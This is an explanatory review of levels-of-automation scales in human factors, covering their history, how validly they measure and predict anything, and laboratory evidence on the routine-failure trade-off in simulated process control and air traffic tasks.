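# Are levels of automation a valid measure? The human-factors dispute and what it means for military autonomy scales

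## What are levels of automation, and what are they supposed to do?

A level of automation is a rank on a scale of how much of a task a machine does or decides, from none of it to all of it. The best-known scale dates from 1978, though *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* traces earlier attempts back to the end of the 1950s. The scales come from human factors, the field of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with equipment. Engineers have since applied them to airliners, cars, ships and, under the name "levels of autonomy", military vehicles. Many arrangements lie between doing a job by hand and leaving it to a machine, and it helps to have names for them. Researchers disagree about whether the ranks measure anything, and about whether designers can use a rank to predict how people will perform at the controls.

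Software in an intensive care unit might read the monitors around a patient's bed, raise an alert when the readings look abnormal, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a drug and a dose, and run the infusion pump that delivers the drug. Somebody has to decide which of these jobs the software does and which stay with the doctors and nurses. Human-factors researchers call that decision function allocation.

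### The Fitts list

Histories of function allocation usually start with *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report on the future of air traffic control by ten American psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. The report compared people with the machines of the day. It listed six things that people did better: detecting faint light or sound, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. It listed five that machines did better: responding quickly with smooth and precise force, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

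If the hospital followed the list literally, it would have the pump deliver the drug steadily and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. But Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and they rated some of their own statements as little better than informed opinion. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, called the list well out of date, because sensors and computers had overtaken people on many of the points where Fitts had judged humans better.

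The Fitts list has persisted even though the facts in it are out of date. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, argue that it survives because it captures the main regularity of automation, that engineers automate what machines do better. But they defend it as a theory that explains allocations engineers have already made, not as a guide to making new ones. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap in trying to make a list at all, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

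Another part of the same chapter matters more for what came later. Fitts and his colleagues sketched four degrees of human participation in a control system:

- fully automatic control, with people needed only to build and maintain the equipment
- automatic control with a person monitoring it, ready to take over
- semi-automatic control in which people routinely perform certain critical functions
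- control by people, with better displays, computers and communication links to help them

This is already a rough scale of automation. The report's main concern was automatic control with a human monitor. People who have little to do for long stretches grow bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who takes over in an emergency also needs to have understood the traffic for some time already, and a bored monitor probably hasn't. The report concluded that machines should, as a rule, monitor people. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted it, wrote in his foreword that readers might well question this conclusion.

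### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

The Fitts list assigns each job to either the human or the machine. That was too coarse for the problem Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were working on at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles that carry sensors and mechanical arms. An operator at the surface could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt, let the computer run the routine, and take back the control stick if something went wrong. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes that very well, so Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels. It is paraphrased here using the example of the infusion pump and a patient whose blood pressure is falling.

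| Level | Division of the work | At the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person works out what to do. The machine only carries it out. | The doctor chooses a drug and a rate and keys them into the pump. |
| 2 | The computer sets out the options. | A screen lists the drugs that could raise the pressure. |
| 3 | The computer sets out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore. | The same list appears with one drug highlighted. |
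| 4 | The computer selects one action. The person decides whether to do it. | The screen shows one drug at one dose. The doctor keys it in, or doesn't. |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. | The doctor presses "confirm" and the pump starts. |
| 6 | The computer selects an action, announces it, and carries it out unless the person stops it in time. | A countdown runs. The pump starts unless someone presses "stop". |
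| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did. | The pump starts, and a message reports the dose. |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only on request. | Staff see the dose only if they look it up. |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides to. | The software reports some doses and leaves others unreported. |
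| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone. | The software decides whether to treat the falling pressure and whether staff hear of it. |

Different steps on the scale change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the software offers fewer options, but the doctor still has to act. If the doctor does nothing, the pump withholds the drug at level 5 but delivers it at level 6. Researchers call level 6 veto control, or management by exception. Levels 7 to 9 differ mainly in how much the staff find out about what the pump does.

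There is also more than one version of the scale. PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, prints a revised version in which a machine still carries out the physical operation at level 1, as in the original. In Sheridan's 2014 restatement, the computer offers no help at level 1, and there are only nine levels because he left out the one at which the computer decides whether to report. At level 9 on the 1978 scale, the computer may choose to keep people informed, while at level 9 on the 2014 scale it ignores them altogether, so anyone who quotes a level number should say which scale it comes from.

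### Endsley and Kaber, and the person out of the loop

Part of the later interest in the middle of the scale came from the problem that had worried Fitts, which human-factors researchers now describe with the terms "situation awareness" and "out of the loop". Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A nurse has it if she notices that the blood pressure is dropping, understands that the patient is bleeding, and expects the pressure to drop further within minutes. A person is out of the loop when they have stopped following a task because a machine is doing it. If the pump has adjusted the dose by itself for three hours and then fails, a nurse who has been busy with other patients must first work out what it was doing and why. Sheridan notes that diagnosing a failure and regaining control can take much longer than designers expect.

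Mica Endsley and David Kaber (1999) saw intermediate levels as a possible remedy. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, they reasoned that people who keep a real share of the work will keep following it and be better prepared when the automation breaks down. To study this, they needed a scale that defined the person's share. They divided a task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Each of their ten levels assigns these functions to the human, the computer or both. In ascending order, the levels are manual control, action support, batch processing, shared control, decision support, blended decision making, rigid system, automated decision making, supervisory control and full automation.

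At Endsley and Kaber's fifth level, decision support, the doctor and the software both watch the patient and propose treatments, the doctor chooses one, and the pump delivers it. At the seventh, a rigid system, only the software draws up the options, and the doctor must pick from them. At the ninth, supervisory control, the software does everything while the doctor watches and can step in. These numbers do not match those of the 1978 scale, where level 5 means that the computer chooses and the doctor approves its choice.

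### Four stages of a task

Both scales give a system a single level, which can be awkward when its functions are automated to different degrees. The hospital system might issue alerts without any human help but only suggest treatments, which doctors can accept or ignore, so it is unclear which level it should get.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by first asking which part of the task the machine does. They distinguished four stages, each of which has a matching component in the hospital system: acquiring information (the alert that draws attention to abnormal readings), analysing it (the diagnosis), choosing an action (the treatment recommendation) and carrying it out (the pump). Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high, so a system is described by four values.

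The four values can vary fairly independently. A hospital could fully automate diagnosis and leave treatment to a physician, or have a physician make the diagnosis and automate the choice of drug that follows. The ten levels of 1978 mostly cover choosing and carrying out an action, with little about alerts and diagnoses. A profile is less convenient than a single number, so researchers later proposed a combined ranking, the degree of automation, in which a higher level and a later stage both count as more automation.

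Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model to designers as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In outline, a designer picks a stage and a provisional level, then considers how that choice would affect people's workload, situation awareness, skills and tendency to trust the machine too much. The designer next considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, then adjusts the level and repeats the evaluation.

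### Four uses of a scale

By this point the scales have come to serve several purposes, and distinguishing these purposes makes much of the later argument easier to follow.

The most modest use of levels of automation is to describe a system. Kaber's *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* reports a project for NASA that sorted the automatic flight modes of an airliner, the MD-11, into the levels he and Endsley had defined. For each mode, his team worked out what the pilot did and what the computer did, then matched the result to a level. Most modes landed low on the scale, and often they only helped pilots carry out flight control actions. To get examples of the higher levels, the team had to imagine an expert system that would write flight plans and choose among them. The result is a useful inventory, but it doesn't predict how well anyone will fly.

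Prediction requires much more, because a system's position on the scale has to forecast how people and machines will perform together. The most prominent forecast is the routine-failure trade-off, in which more automation improves normal performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. If that is right, moving the infusion pump from level 5 to level 7 should speed up treatment on ordinary nights and slow down the recovery on the night the dosing software fails. Forecasts like this need a great many measurements of human performance, and Fitts asked for a research programme to supply them. Jamieson and Skraaning say in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the field still largely lacks these data more than 65 years later, and they cite Price's 1985 judgment that it would probably never have them.

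Designers may also use a scale as a guide, which can depend on prediction a lot or very little. Sheridan concluded from the research that some intermediate level between full automation and full human control is best. A hospital that buys a level 5 pump for that reason is relying on a prediction. Another hospital might use the table only to notice that "confirm" and "stop" buttons are separate options it should discuss before ordering, which would have some value even if every prediction were wrong.

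Finally, people can use a scale to set rules or permissions. The engineering society SAE publishes six levels of driving automation, and armed forces have used levels of autonomy to state how independent a vehicle is or should be. A hospital board might forbid any pump above level 5 to give opioids. For this purpose, the boundaries between levels have to be clear enough for an inspector to check, and they have to fall where the risk changes. Sheridan's level 6 is a usable description but a poor rule, because the computer allows "a restricted time for human veto" and the length of that time isn't specified. Two seconds and ten minutes would both qualify, but two seconds is too short for a busy nurse to respond.

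A scale can therefore succeed at one of these jobs and fail at another, and evidence about one does not settle the rest. Researchers distinguish between kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a scale measures the one thing it claims to measure. If the pump at level 8 differs from the pump at level 7 only in what it reports, 8 may not be "more automation" in the same sense that 6 is more than 5. Predictive validity is whether a position on the scale forecasts performance. External validity is whether a result from one setting holds in another. For example, students who learned a simulated dosing task that morning may react to a failure quite differently from nurses with fifteen years in intensive care. Clear definitions are enough for a scale used only for labelling, but a scale used to justify the choice of a pump for a ward must accurately forecast performance on that ward.

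The main critics are Greg Jamieson, Gyrd Skraaning, Sidney Dekker and David Woods. Jamieson and Skraaning base their doubts about prediction on two decades of realistic simulator studies of industrial process control. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how people and machines can work as a team instead of asking "who does what". Kaber, the most explicit defender, grants that individual experiments conflict, but he wants finer scales and would not discard the present ones without a replacement. Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the four-stage model, has defended its predictions with pooled results from many experiments.

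## Can automation be ranked on a single scale?

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who came second but not how far behind the winner that runner was. An interval scale also has equal steps. On a thermometer, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the rise from 20 to 30. Averaging the numbers or calling one gap twice as large as another makes sense only if the steps are equal.

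Levels of automation are ordinal at best. On the ten-level scale of 1978, the step from 5 to 6 means that the software goes ahead if a doctor does nothing, where before it would have waited. The step from 8 to 9 lets the software choose what it reports. These changes have no common unit, so a ward with one device at level 2 and another at level 8 doesn't average level 5. A designer can still claim that an intermediate level works best, if "intermediate" means only "between the extremes".

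Even if a scale only ranks systems, every step has to change the same attribute, and any two systems have to be comparable, so that one ranks higher or the two are equal. If either condition fails, the scale has a construct validity problem, because its numbers don't measure one thing called "automation".

### What changes from one level to the next

The ten levels do not clearly meet the first requirement. The steps from 2 to 4 change how many options the computer offers, the step from 5 to 6 changes who has to act, and the steps from 7 to 9 change only what the computer tells people afterwards.

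Parasuraman and colleagues published a version of the table in 2000. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, reproduces its heading as "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection". The heading describes levels 2 to 6 adequately but fits levels 7 to 9 poorly, because there the machine has already made its selection and all that remains to be settled is who gets a message.

One infusion pump displays a five-minute countdown before each dose, during which anyone can stop it, but leaves no record afterwards. Another starts without warning and reports every dose at once. The second pump has more control over the treatment, but the first leaves staff knowing less about what it has done. The first pump has no obvious place in the table, because its countdown belongs at level 6 and its lack of a record belongs near the top.

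One answer is that a duty to report is itself a limit on independence. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, ranks relationships between a supervisor and a subordinate this way. The top category is "full" authority, in which the subordinate carries out the task without having to report to anyone. Next is "inform", in which the subordinate must report but the supervisor cannot override, followed by "override", "approval", "recommend", "monitor" and "none". This order is sensible for two arrangements that differ only in reporting, but it doesn't rank the two pumps, because a machine can combine any reporting rule with any rule about vetoes.

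Experiments are also harder to interpret when one step on the scale changes several things at once. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) discusses an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, which compared two aids for handling faults in a simulated industrial process. One aid diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair, while the other also carried out the repair unless the operator vetoed it. After the aids broke down completely, people who had used the second one did better by hand, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. However, the veto had a fixed time limit, so the two groups had also worked under different time pressure. Manzey and his co-authors conclude that this difference, along with strong practice effects, makes the results difficult to interpret.

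### Ranking by stage and level together

Degree of automation, which combines stages and levels into one ranking, is a more careful attempt to order systems. Manzey and colleagues illustrate it with alarms. A master alarm, which signals only that something is wrong, has a lower degree of automation than a system that identifies the critical situation. A system that also recommends a response ranks higher still.

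The ranking rests on three postulates, all of which assume that everything else about the systems is equal:

1. A higher level of automation is more automation.
2. A later stage of automation is more automation.
3. It follows that a combination of higher levels and more automated stages is more automation.

These postulates settle three kinds of comparison but not a fourth. The table applies them to software for a patient whose blood pressure is falling. Here, "low" means the software lists several possibilities, and "high" means it chooses one.

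| What differs | Aid A | Aid B | Which is more automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | Lists possible diagnoses (low) | Settles on one diagnosis (high) | B |
| Stage only | Settles on one diagnosis (high) | Settles on one treatment (high) | B |
| Both, in the same direction | Lists possible diagnoses (low) | Settles on one treatment (high) | B |
| Both, in opposite directions | Settles on one diagnosis (high) | Lists possible treatments (low) | No answer |

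The second row depends on a convention. Aid B ranks higher only because of the second postulate, since naming the disease is not obviously less work than naming the drug. The convention is less arbitrary than it looks, because designers who automate a later stage have usually automated the earlier ones too. Software that names the drug will often have named the disease as well.

The aids in the fourth row are harder to rank. Aid A diagnoses internal bleeding from the monitor readings and enters the diagnosis in the record without review. The doctor then decides on the treatment without help. With aid B, the doctor diagnoses the bleeding unaided, and the software then lists possible treatments for the doctor to choose from. Aid A takes over more of its stage, but aid B intervenes at a later stage.

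Assigning points doesn't settle which aid is more automated, because the ranking depends on how the points are weighted. Suppose each aid gets 0, 1 or 2 points for its share of the diagnosis and the same for its share of the treatment decision. Aid A gets 2 for diagnosis and 0 for treatment, while aid B gets 0 for diagnosis and 1 for treatment. If a treatment point is worth 1.5 diagnosis points, A scores higher, 2 to 1.5. If it is worth 3, B scores higher, 3 to 2. Both weightings satisfy all three postulates, so the postulates cannot show which is right. Choosing between them would require a scale that measures steps in diagnosis and steps in treatment in a common unit. Proponents of the measure concede this and have no confidence that anyone has built such a scale or can.

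Mathematicians call an order of this kind a partial order. It ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Its rankings are consistent, so if C is above B and B is above A, then C is above A. Unranked items are not tied, because the order doesn't compare them at all. Anyone who gives each of the two aids a single number is therefore comparing them on some other basis.

### More dimensions, fewer rankings

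Automation can vary in more than the four stages. Miller argues that Sheridan's levels describe authority, or how far the machine can act without approval, and have little to do with which tasks it performs. He adds two more dimensions, abstraction and aggregation. Abstraction is how broad a task a person can hand over. An assistant who can act on "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" has more independence than one who needs instructions about the booking site, the hotel and the car. Aggregation is how many resources the assistant controls. An assistant who may spend $5,000 without asking has more independence than one who must ask before spending $100.

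Adding a dimension to the comparison can leave a ranked pair of systems unranked, but a pair that was already unranked stays unranked. Suppose one pump doses without approval but controls only one drug, while another needs approval and controls twenty. The first ranks higher if only authority counts. If the number of drugs counts too, neither ranks above the other.

Simmler and Frischknecht (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, written for people who must assign legal and managerial responsibility. They separate automation, the share of the task that the machine performs, from what they call technical autonomy, which is how independently the machine works out its behaviour. This differs from the military meaning of autonomy. Each gets its own axis with five levels. Two diagnostic programs might perform the same share of a diagnosis even though one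 applies fixed rules to a restricted set of data and the other draws on outside networks and learns from past cases. On their account, two fully automated cars can likewise differ a great deal if one always gives the same output for the same input and the other adapts.

A defender of levels could reply that this is unfair. A thermometer isn't faulty because it ignores humidity, and a scale of automation needn't record spending limits or machine learning. That seems right as far as it goes. The reply works less well against another of Miller's examples, which varies only the authority. A drone has to fly over a target and photograph it. Miller divides the mission into parts and notes that each could carry its own permission:

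- For getting airborne, the automation submits a plan and waits for approval.
- For the flight to the target, it has full authority and need not report.
- For the photograph, it only recommends what to do.
- For the last part of the mission, which Miller calls "destage", it acts and then reports.

Rating the drone by the highest rank in that list would suggest that it operates almost unsupervised, while using the lowest would suggest that it only gives advice. Averaging the ranks would be meaningless because the scale is ordinal and doesn't measure the distance between levels. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later made a similar point about systems that operate at several levels at once.

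### What the boundaries between levels leave out

Miller also raised a problem that would affect a scale with only one dimension. In his 2005 paper, he called levels a "convenient parsing" of the huge range of ways people and automation can interact. Each level labels a range of fairly similar arrangements. In 2018 he developed the point by considering how designers divide a complex problem of human-automation interaction into discrete levels. Kaber (2019) summarises the argument in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*: dividing the problem this way can reveal some causal links between features of the automation and human performance, but it also omits details that designers need when they work out how the person and the machine will interact.

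A single scale can lose details such as the length of the veto period, which the 1978 scale leaves open at level 6. A pump that waits two seconds behaves much like one at level 7. A pump that waits ten minutes beside an attentive nurse behaves much like one at level 5, since the nurse in effect approves each dose by letting it run. Two pumps at level 6 can therefore differ more from each other than each does from a pump at a neighbouring level. Miller acknowledges the same gap in his own "override" category. He notes that supervisor and subordinate might agree on a waiting period, but that the person may still intervene too late or destabilise the system by intervening.

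A continuous quantity can reasonably be divided into classes. Doctors, for example, divide blood pressure into normal and high, which is useful if patients in the same class need roughly the same treatment. Levels of automation would be just as useful if the arrangements within each level affected people in roughly the same way. Experiments, rather than clearer definitions of the levels, would have to show whether they do.

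Miller's remedy, as Kaber summarizes it, is to describe the mental models, or pictures of the task and of each other, that people and machines share, and how they use them to negotiate who does what. This would give designers some of the missing detail but not another scale, which someone who has to compare several proposals quickly may still want.

Wickens is more optimistic about the degree-of-automation model. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions can answer some of Kaber's doubts about its use in design. According to Kaber, Wickens wants such changes partly because people's responses jump at certain points as automation increases. If so, a coarse scale with boundaries at those jumps would lose less than Miller fears. Pooled experiments point to one possible jump, between software that analyses a situation and software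 that helps choose the action.

### Comparing two versions of one system

For many purposes a partial order is enough. Manzey and colleagues built three aids for a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The first diagnosed a fault and left the rest to the operator. The second gave the same diagnosis and added a list of the actions needed. The third gave both and carried out the actions itself once the operator had confirmed them. Each aid did everything the previous one did and more, so the three can be ranked without deciding how much a diagnosis is worth compared with a repair.

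Much of the research makes this kind of comparison. None of the 18 experiments that researchers later pooled to test the routine-failure trade-off compared a higher level at an earlier stage with a lower level at a later one. The trade-off also requires only that systems can be ordered from less to more automated, because it claims that recovery from failure gets worse as automation increases. Manufacturers often face the same kind of comparison when the next release of a product keeps the old functions and adds one. A hospital deciding whether to switch on its pump's automatic dosing can ask how more automation would affect its staff without assigning the pump a number.

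The defence has limits even here. A ranking doesn't show whether the gap between the second and third aids equals the gap between the first and second, so it cannot establish whether harm grows in proportion to automation. It is also hard to keep everything else equal, because a new release may come with a new screen, a shorter veto period or more reliable software, and any of these could change how people perform.

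The defence fails completely when somebody uses one number to compare systems that differ in several ways. Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, tried to sort three early automated vehicles into levels. The Mercedes system was faster than Induct's vehicle but less automated. The Mercedes was also slower and less capable than Google's car, but worked on more roads. Each was better than the others at some things and worse at others, as in the fourth row of the table.

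An agency that required "at least level 4" from vehicles like these would first have to decide which differences count, and anyone who read the rule later could not tell from the number what the agency had decided. Templeton also raised this problem with SAE, which publishes the levels of driving automation. SAE kept the numbers, but he writes in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* that the second version of its standard added wording, partly at his urging, that readers should not take them as an ordering.

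## What do the laboratory experiments show?

In a typical laboratory experiment on levels of automation, volunteers learn a simulated task and work with one version of an automated aid for an hour or two. The aid then breaks down or gives a wrong answer, and the experimenters check whether people whose aid did more of the work cope worse than people whose aid did less.

The main prediction is the routine-failure trade-off, the idea that more automation helps while it works and hurts when it fails. Researchers also call it the lumberjack effect, because the tallest trees fall hardest. When a machine breaks down completely, the relevant measure is return-to-manual performance, or how well people do the job by hand after a period of not doing it. This performance is likely to decline because people check a reliable machine less often, give their spare attention to other work, and lose manual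 skills without practice.

A hospital can't decide how much to automate from the trade-off alone. Suppose a more automated infusion pump saves a nurse ten seconds on every dose but takes her five extra minutes whenever it fails. Thirty good doses make up for one failure, so the hospital gains time if the pump fails less than once in 31 doses. A real hospital would weigh harm to patients more heavily than seconds, but it would still need to know the size of the gain, the size of the loss and how often failures happen. It would also want to know how recovery from failures changes as automation increases. If recovery got worse only beyond some degree of automation, the hospital could gain time by automating up to that point without making recovery worse.

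### Two experiments

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the expert system failed, people took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people take in less when they watch a machine decide than when they decide for themselves. Researchers often cite the experiment to support medium levels of automation.

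Manzey and colleagues tested their three space-capsule aids on 56 engineering students. The first aid gave only a diagnosis, the second also listed actions to take, and the third also carried out those actions. Fourteen students worked by hand throughout. The others worked by hand for a 40-minute block, had one of the aids for the next three blocks, and went back to working by hand for the fifth.

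While the aids worked, the results fitted the prediction. Students with the most automated aid identified a fault in 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for each of the other two aids. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, so these students were faster because they accepted it sooner. For the most complicated faults, they also skipped more of the steps needed to check the diagnosis, so some of their speed came from checking less.

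Returning to manual work had a smaller effect. No group became worse at diagnosing faults. Students who had used the two less automated aids became better at keeping the oxygen within limits by hand, while those who had used the most automated aid became slightly worse. This difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined the two less automated groups and compared them with the third, but they described the evidence as weak. The difference may also reflect lost practice more than lost awareness, because the students with the less automated aids had kept controlling the oxygen by hand.

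Near the end of the fourth block, each aid gave one wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 identified that fault correctly. But 43% of students with the diagnosis-only aid followed its wrong diagnosis, as did 50% of those whose aid also listed actions and 36% of those with the most automated aid. Students with an aid were thus more likely to get the fault wrong, but the differences among the three aids were not significant. Most of the students who went wrong had opened every reading they needed to spot the mistake. Manzey and colleagues suggest that they looked at the readings without really taking them in.

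### How a whole experiment becomes one number

Some other experiments supported the trade-off, others found no sign of it, and most were too small to settle much on their own. In 2014 four researchers, two of whom had worked on the space-capsule experiment, published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A meta-analysis pools results from separate studies, usually by averaging their effect sizes, but few of the original papers reported these, so the team used ranks instead.

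For each experiment, they ranked the aids from least to most automated. They then ranked the same aids by how well people performed with them, but only where the difference was statistically significant. If it wasn't, the aids got tied ranks. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, then turned the experiment into one number between −1 and 1. When no two aids tie on automation, the formula is

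tau = (C − D) / √(P × (P − T))

where P is the number of pairs of aids, C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and T is the number tied on performance.

Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and people do significantly better with the most automated one but equally well with the other two.

| Pair of aids | Result | Counts towards |
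|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | No significant difference | T |
| Low and high | Better with high | C |
| Medium and high | Better with high | C |

Here P is 3, C is 2, D is 0 and T is 1, so tau is 2 / √(3 × 2), or .816. If people had done significantly worse with the most automated aid, tau would be −.816. Return-to-manual performance in the space-capsule experiment has this value because only the most automated aid caused a loss.

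This scoring ignores the size of a loss, so a loss of two seconds and a loss of two minutes get the same score if both are significant. It also obscures where the loss starts. The score of −.816 describes performance that stays flat and then drops once across the three aids, though it looks like a steady decline. The hospital choosing a pump needs to know how large the loss is and where it starts, and it can't learn either from the correlation.

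### The averages

The team averaged the scores for each kind of outcome. The p-value in the last column is the probability of getting an average at least that far from zero in the predicted direction if the degree of automation made no difference.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | .51 | .0005 |
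| Return-to-manual performance on the main task | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Routine performance on side tasks | 8 | .29 | .042 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

The signs all match the prediction, and the team concluded that the results confirmed the trade-off "fairly conclusively". They also rejected the advice that medium automation is best, arguing that each increase in automation adds some risk, even at low levels.

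The result for routine performance is the firmest, with positive scores in 12 of the 16 experiments, zero in three and a negative score in only one. But .51 probably overstates the benefit of more automation, because the team ranked manual work as the lowest level. If three aids all beat manual work but perform equally well, the experiment scores .71 even though the more automated aids did no better than the less automated ones.

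The same problem affects situation awareness. The team counted following a wrong recommendation as a sign of poor awareness, alongside direct tests of what people knew. The space-capsule experiment has an awareness score of −.71, exactly what the formula gives when three aids are all worse than manual work and no different from one another. The wrong diagnoses produced that pattern, so the score seems to reflect whether people had an aid at all, much more than how much the aid automated.

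The evidence on recovery is thinner. The nine scores behind the average of −.34 are −1, −.84, −.82, −.41, −.33, 0, 0, .03 and .33. Five are in the predicted direction, three are at or near zero, and one is in the opposite direction. Endsley, Kaber or both authored four of these experiments, and the Berlin laboratory where Manzey works ran two more. Given this overlap, the test is generous in treating the nine scores as independent.

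The test is also one-tailed and counts only departures from zero in the predicted direction. That is defensible, since the team had predicted the direction, but it halves the p-value. A two-tailed test on the same figures gives about .06 for recovery and .10 for situation awareness, both above the usual threshold of .05. For workload, the published test statistic of −1.28 from 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about .11, twice the one in the table.

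Scoring non-significant differences as ties can also hide real effects. With ten people per group, researchers will miss a moderate loss that they would detect with a hundred, and scoring the result as a tie pulls the average towards zero. The team acknowledged that they might have underestimated some trends for this reason. But the average gives small experiments as much weight as large ones, so a chance result from a few dozen students can change it substantially. With only nine scores, it is hard to know which error is larger.

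None of the 18 experiments exposed people to automation failures during training, and such exposure might reduce the effect. In earlier work that Manzey and colleagues describe, people who had never seen their aid fail during practice were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. In their own follow-up with 88 students, all using the most automated aid, failures affected people more strongly than a run of correct advice did. Most of the pooled experiments also used students, so the averages mainly describe novices encountering their first or second failure.

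### The boundary between analysing and choosing

The 2014 team thought they had found a point on the scale where the risk jumps, which would be the most useful result for a designer. They placed it between automation that analyses information and automation that helps to choose an action. If they were right, a hospital could let software diagnose falling blood pressure at little risk, but staff would be much worse prepared for a breakdown if the software also recommended the drug. The team based their explanation on a finding from memory research that people remember things better when they have produced them themselves. A doctor who has to choose each treatment would therefore keep track of the patient, which helps when the software stops.

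Six of the 18 experiments compared aids on both sides of this boundary. For these six, the team reported a correlation of .68 with routine performance and −.90 with return-to-manual performance, much stronger than the averages for the whole sample. (The six routine scores in their table actually average .74.)

The reported correlation of −.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, because the other four have no return-to-manual score. The two are the space-capsule experiment (−.82) and another from the same Berlin laboratory (−1), and their average of −.91 matches the reported figure apart from rounding. The evidence that performance losses from automation failure jump at this boundary therefore comes from 74 students who had automated aids, all using the same simulated life-support system.

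The other Berlin experiment compared only two aids, so its score had to be 1 or −1 unless the result was a tie. Its 32 students worked one session by day and another at night, after more than 20 hours awake. Only those with the more automated aid had considerably more trouble returning to manual work at night than by day. The score of −1 does not show that the effect of automation depended on sleep loss.

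Neither experiment shows the loss starting at the boundary between diagnosing a fault and choosing an action. In the space-capsule experiment, students whose aid recommended actions recovered as well as those whose aid only diagnosed faults. The loss appeared only when the aid also carried out the actions. The sleep experiment compared only an aid that diagnosed faults with one that did everything after confirmation, so it can't separate the effect of choosing actions from the effect of carrying them out. Manzey and colleagues also note that Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found return-to-manual problems mainly with automation that carried out actions. If there is a jump, the limited evidence suggests it is at least as likely to fall between choosing an action and carrying it out.

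The evidence for the boundary is stronger when the aid gives wrong advice than when it breaks down. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice forming on an aircraft. One aid told them whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the aid that recommended a response. This fits the idea that advice about actions is riskier than advice about the situation. However, students in the space-capsule experiment followed wrong diagnoses at similar rates with all three aids, so the result doesn't hold everywhere.

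The team found the boundary by searching the existing results for what distinguished the experiments with the strongest trade-offs. They also tried the participants' expertise, the number of side tasks and the design of the display, but none made a detectable difference. This is a sensible way to find a hypothesis, but the same experiments cannot also test it independently. Without the two Berlin experiments, the average return-to-manual score for the remaining seven is −.17, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

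### Experiments and meta-analyses since 2025

Newer work supports the trade-off best for reaction time, and less well for failure detection and situation awareness.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the recent tests. In it, 204 students managed simulated air traffic and had to keep aircraft from passing too close to each other. For half the students, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. For the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself by making one aircraft climb. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30, and the students had to catch them.

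Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a missed conflict, a small to moderate effect relative to the variation between students. They were about as likely to resolve it, and they didn't report significantly lower workload. This supports the claim that more automation worsens performance when the automation fails, but only for speed, not accuracy. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure routine conflict detection, so the experiment can't show whether the more automated version improved it. As in the sleep experiment, one version analysed information and the other carried out an action, with no version in between, so the comparison doesn't locate the boundary more precisely.

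One of their results counts against a common explanation of the trade-off, that automation leaves people with too little to do. Students were 1.75 times less likely to catch a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. Too much work seems to have been the problem, at least in this simulation.

Another air traffic experiment from the University of Western Australia, also published in 2025, produced a result that the trade-off doesn't predict. Each of its 192 participants faced only one failure. When participants had only one aid and it failed, the miss rate was 42 percentage points higher if the aid was highlighting than if it was automatic conflict resolution. People had apparently relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. When participants had both aids and only the conflict resolution failed, they noticed the failure 23.6 seconds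 sooner than people who had conflict resolution alone.

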